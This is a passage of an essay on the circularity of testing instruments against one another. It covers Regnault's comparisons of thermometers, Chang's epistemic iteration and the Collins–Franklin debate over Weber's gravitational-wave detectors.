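| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The type of glass matters because the bulb expands too, and different glasses expand by different amounts. *Why be concerned about how an instrument is calibrated?* explains that the level in the tube depends on the volume of mercury relative to the glass. Two thermometers made of different glass agree at 0 and 100 because they are set at those points, but the difference between their readings grows above 100.

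An air thermometer is a bulb of air kept at a constant volume while its pressure rises with heat. If *P*₀ is the pressure in melting ice and *P*₁₀₀ the pressure in steam, the temperature at pressure *P* is, apart from small corrections,

*t* = 100 × (*P* − *P*₀) ÷ (*P*₁₀₀ − *P*₀).

This formula assumes that pressure rises evenly with temperature, which is no better proven than the even expansion of mercury. But air passed Regnault's test. He filled one instrument to a pressure of about 763 mm of mercury at 0°C and another to about 583 mm. At the highest temperature he compared, they read 339.68 and 339.39.

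Regnault's apparatus contained a mercury thermometer, the kind he had just discredited. He used it to measure the temperature of the small amount of air in the thin connecting tubes, where an error would barely change the result. Chang defends this because Regnault was testing the final readings. If the mercury thermometer had distorted them, the air thermometers would probably have disagreed with one another.

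### Why agreement can refute a standard but not prove it

The test depends on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can't have two values in the same situation. If two thermometers in one bath read 354.0 and 360.5, at least one of them is wrong. An experimenter can tell this without knowing the true temperature or which thermometer is wrong.

Agreement between thermometers does not guarantee that they are right. Suppose every air thermometer reads *t* + 0.0004 × *t* × (*t* − 100) when the true temperature is *t*. They will all be right at 0 and 100 degrees, but they will read 49 at 50 degrees and 385 at 350 degrees. Regnault could change the density of the air without finding a discrepancy, because the error would show up only if he varied something that affected it.

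A thermometer that passed one test could still fail a more precise one later. Regnault had also compared air with hydrogen and with carbon dioxide, and found differences of only about 0.2°C. He attributed these to experimental error and concluded that one gas would do as well as another. But according to *High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century handbook, Pierre Chappuis later made much more precise measurements and found systematic differences between the gases, mostly a few hundredths of a degree or less between 0 and 100°C. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures then had to specify one gas at one pressure, and chose hydrogen.

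A defender of mercury could have done the same by specifying the glass. In Regnault's figures, mercury in ordinary glass stays within 0.3 degrees of the air thermometer up to 250 degrees. Strictly, he refuted only the claim that any mercury thermometer will do. Mercury in one carefully specified glass might have passed, and the test alone couldn't have shown whether it or air was closer to the true temperature. Chang accepts this limit. Removing the theoretical assumptions makes a failure more convincing because fewer other things could explain it, but two types that disagree might both pass, or every type might fail.

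Someone might answer that the chosen thermometer can't be wrong, because "temperature" means whatever it reads. This is the constitution claim for thermometers. Regnault's results don't contradict it, but they show that defining temperature by mercury in crystal would make most gases, and mercury in all other kinds of glass, behave in a more complicated way above 100 degrees. We would also have no explanation for why the departures grow so regularly. A more sophisticated conventionalist would choose whichever thermometer makes the laws of heat simplest, and would then have to do much the same experiments as a realist.

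Further support for air thermometers came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who defined an absolute temperature scale in terms of the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out. This scale doesn't depend on the properties of any particular substance. Thomson and James Joule then did experiments which, according to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the scale in practice. These experiments still relied on thermometers, so they didn't avoid the circularity of testing thermometers with thermometers, but they could have shown that air thermometers disagreed with the scale.

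### Letting the instrument correct the feeling

Chang calls this way of making progress epistemic iteration. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* quotes a definition in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before "in order to enhance the achievement of certain epistemic goals". The earliest stage in thermometry is the feeling of hot and cold. People then noticed that liquid in a glass tube rises when things feel warmer and falls when they feel colder. Such a device, without numbers, is called a thermoscope. At first, people's only reason to trust it was that it agreed with how things felt.

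Once people had the thermoscope, they could use it to check their sense of hot and cold. If you hold your left hand in hot water and your right hand in cold water for a while, then move both into a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the left hand and warm to the right. A thermoscope gives one reading for the bucket. If we assume the water has a single temperature, at least one of the two feelings is wrong. People decided to trust the thermoscope when it conflicted with feeling, although feeling had given them their only reason to trust it in the first place.

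Early investigators could use thermometers to correct some feelings of hot and cold without undermining their reason for trusting thermometers, because that reason required only that feelings are *usually* a good guide. Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them, which he can do because the glasses work well enough.

One of Chang's examples can be worked through with numbers. An experimenter wants to know what temperature two liquids reach when she mixes them, but the cup's own temperature affects the result. She could avoid this by first bringing the cup to the mixture's temperature, but that is what she is trying to find. Suppose the liquids start at 0°C and 100°C and would settle at 40°C without the cup, and the cup has a fifth of their combined heat capacity. If the cup starts at temperature *c*, the mixture will settle at (5 × 40 + *c*) ÷ 6.

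She first guesses 50 for the cup and gets 41.7. She brings the cup to 41.7, repeats the experiment with fresh liquid and gets 40.3. A third round gives 40.05. If her first guess had been 0, she would have gotten 33.3, 38.9 and 39.8. Each round removes five-sixths of the error because five-sixths of the result comes from the liquids, which don't depend on her guess.

Whether the circle is vicious depends on that contribution. If she had only copied her guess from her notes each time, the numbers would have agreed perfectly and she would have learned nothing. The procedure also cannot detect some errors. If the thermometer read 2 degrees too high throughout, she would settle on 42 and need a different kind of thermometer to discover the error.

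The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives a more general defence, drawn from Chang and Bas van Fraassen. Scientists refine their answers to "what is temperature?" and "what measures it?" together, which brings theory and instruments into closer fit. On this view, the process seems unjustified only to someone who insists on starting without presuppositions, and the same insistence makes the problem of the criterion look insoluble. I think this defence needs something like the liquids in the cup, because a closer fit is much better evidence when an experiment could have revealed a mismatch. It is weak evidence when people can produce it by adjusting both sides, as they can with a rulebook and the decisions made under it.

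Chang judges progress by virtues such as precision, consistency and scope, because nobody can check a thermometer directly against the true temperature. He doesn't claim that iteration leads to the truth, and he allows that some lines of inquiry are dead ends, as alchemy was for people trying to make gold. A sceptic can fairly point out that this leaves the final step, from "these methods agree" to "they are right", unproven.

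The freezing point of mercury shows how large that step can be. In 1837, the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured it with a thermocouple, which turns heat into an electric current, after checking the thermocouple against an air thermometer. He got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that, as NYU reports. The expansion of air, the current in a thermocouple and the expansion of alcohol are different effects, so they would be unlikely to agree unless they all depended on roughly the same thing, which they did. But the modern value is about −38.8°C, so Pouillet's readings were closer to one another than to the correct value.

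### Weber's gravitational wave detectors

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied a case in which the circularity seemed inescapable. Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, was looking for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. He hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. Many other things can make a bar vibrate, so he looked for peaks that occurred at the same time in two bars in different places. He also shifted one bar's record in time and compared the two again, to see how many matches chance would produce.

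In 1969, Weber claimed to be detecting about seven peaks of gravitational radiation a day. Most physicists thought this was far too many, since a universe producing that much radiation would soon burn itself up. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar handout on Collins's account, reports that six other experiments found no waves. Weber criticised all six, and some of his own critics found fault with five.

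Collins called the difficulty the experimenters' regress. Physicists could judge a detector only by whether it gave the right result, but they needed a good detector to learn whether the right result was seven peaks a day or none. Someone building a laser avoids this problem because everyone agrees that a working laser produces a beam.

Collins interviewed the scientists between 1972 and 1975 and asked how they decided whom to believe. Besides technical points, they mentioned the experimenter's honesty, the size and prestige of his university, how he presented his results, and even his nationality. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. In his account, the deciding factor was a forceful publication by a scientist he calls Q, whose group wanted to end the controversy. Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 no one believed Weber, although Weber never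 changed his mind.

Feiten points out that scientists may mention a colleague's reputation even when they also have good technical reasons, so the interviews can't show that they lacked such reasons. Someone short of time may reasonably use reputation to decide which technical paper to read first.

### Franklin's reply and Collins's answer

Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of science, has argued this at length, including in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin 1999). He relied mainly on the published record and found that the critics had good reasons for rejecting Weber's results.

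The first was calibration, in which the critics gave their bars small electrostatic pushes of known strength and checked that the detectors registered them. When Weber eventually did the same, their detectors appeared at least as sensitive as his. His method of analysing the signal was also worse than theirs at finding these pulses. He replied that his method was better at finding gravitational waves, so the waves must not be short pulses. The critics then ran his method on their own data and still found nothing.

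The second was independent checking. The groups exchanged data and programs, which exposed a serious mistake. Weber had reported simultaneous peaks in his own detector and another laboratory's, but the clocks on the two records were set more than four hours apart. By Weber's own standard, a wave should reach both detectors together, so the other groups could tell that his procedure was producing false matches without knowing the right number of waves.

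Franklin had already applied similar reasoning to thermometers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1989 paper in which he and his colleagues consider using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands, but the experimenter can avoid circular reasoning by first checking it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't rely on expansion.

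In *Paper 3*, a short note on his original chapter, Collins answers that calibration need not have settled the dispute. The test used an electrostatic push in place of a gravitational wave, and someone can always deny that the two affect a bar in the same way, since the push acts on one end of the bar and a wave acts on all of it. One researcher tried to improve on this by using the gravity of a small rotating bar, but Weber could have objected that this wasn't a wave either. Collins thinks Weber weakened his case by accepting the electrostatic test. Calibration ended the argument by "controlling interpretative freedom", which required the scientists' agreement. Collins adds that he never called the critics irrational or said that replication was impossible.

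Weber tried one such defence before publishing a detailed answer to his critics in 1976. Nautilus quotes his suggestion that a bar might hold stored energy which a gravitational wave could release, making the bar respond more strongly than anyone expected. A test with electrostatic pushes might then miss the effect.

Collins is right that the evidence didn't compel Weber to give up, and Franklin doesn't need to deny it. Regnault's figures didn't compel anyone to give up mercury either. They disagree about how much Weber's freedom to hold out matters, and I think Franklin has the better case. To keep defending his results, Weber had to make new claims about the shape of the waves or the state of the bar, and other people could test at least some of these. His critics tested the one about long pulses, and the test didn't vindicate him. No property of gravitational waves can explain the four-hour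 mistake. Collins's argument works better against the idea that calibration alone could have shown the critics to be right.

In 2015, two far more sensitive detectors in the United States recorded a gravitational wave, and physicists accepted the result soon after its announcement in February 2016. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, says that people could then judge an experiment's competence by its outcome, as they already could with lasers. He treats this as a social change, which a sociologist should explain without appealing to whether the waves are real. But in August 2017, gravitational wave detectors recorded two neutron stars merging, and less than two seconds later a satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays. Telescopes then found the merger's fading glow. Weber's critics had only stand-ins for a wave, but this was an actual event that instruments built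 to detect light also recorded.

### When a standard can overrule the people who set it up

Regnault, unlike Weber's critics, had a range in which nobody disputed the right answer. Between 0 and 100°C, mercury thermometers made of different glass differed by at most about 0.3°C, according to *High Temperatures*. Thermoscope readings likewise began by matching what people felt with their hands in ordinary cases. If they had never matched, nobody would have had a reason to think the device measured warmth. A new standard therefore has to gain trust by matching earlier judgments before it can overrule any of them.

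A thermometer must also be able to give readings its maker did not expect. The maker decides where the marks go, but after that he does not control where the mercury settles in a particular bath. If he could move the marks whenever he disliked a reading, the readings would only reflect his opinion. This is why it matters that Regnault set his thermometers at 0 and 100 degrees before he compared them at 350.

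A surprising result isn't enough to change the judges' minds, because they can always conclude that the instrument is broken. They change their minds when the result conflicts with something they already accept. Anyone who tries the three buckets believes that the water in the middle one has a single temperature, so she can't trust both hands. Weber accepted that a real signal must reach both detectors at the same time. Neither correction depends on the standing of the person who makes it.

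Agreement from other instruments matters most when they are likely to err in different ways. Regnault would have learned very little from a second thermometer made of the same glass. It also helps to be able to explain the original mistake. The hands are misled because they respond partly to the temperature they have just left, so we also know when we can still rely on them. If both have been in the same room for an hour, the bucket will usually feel the same to both.

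Even then, the new standard overrules the old one only on the question both are used to answer. If you are shivering and think a warm room is cold, the thermometer shows that you are wrong about the room, but not about feeling cold. You may reasonably suspect a fever.

Some subjects may never reach this stage, because people can't agree on a fixed meaning for the term. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardised but the meaning of quality of life can't. Physicists could define "temperature" by what thermometers measure and leave each person to judge whether they feel cold. But if a questionnaire on quality of life omits something a patient cares about, she can object that it measures the wrong thing. Its agreement with other questionnaires that omit the same thing doesn't resolve her objection.
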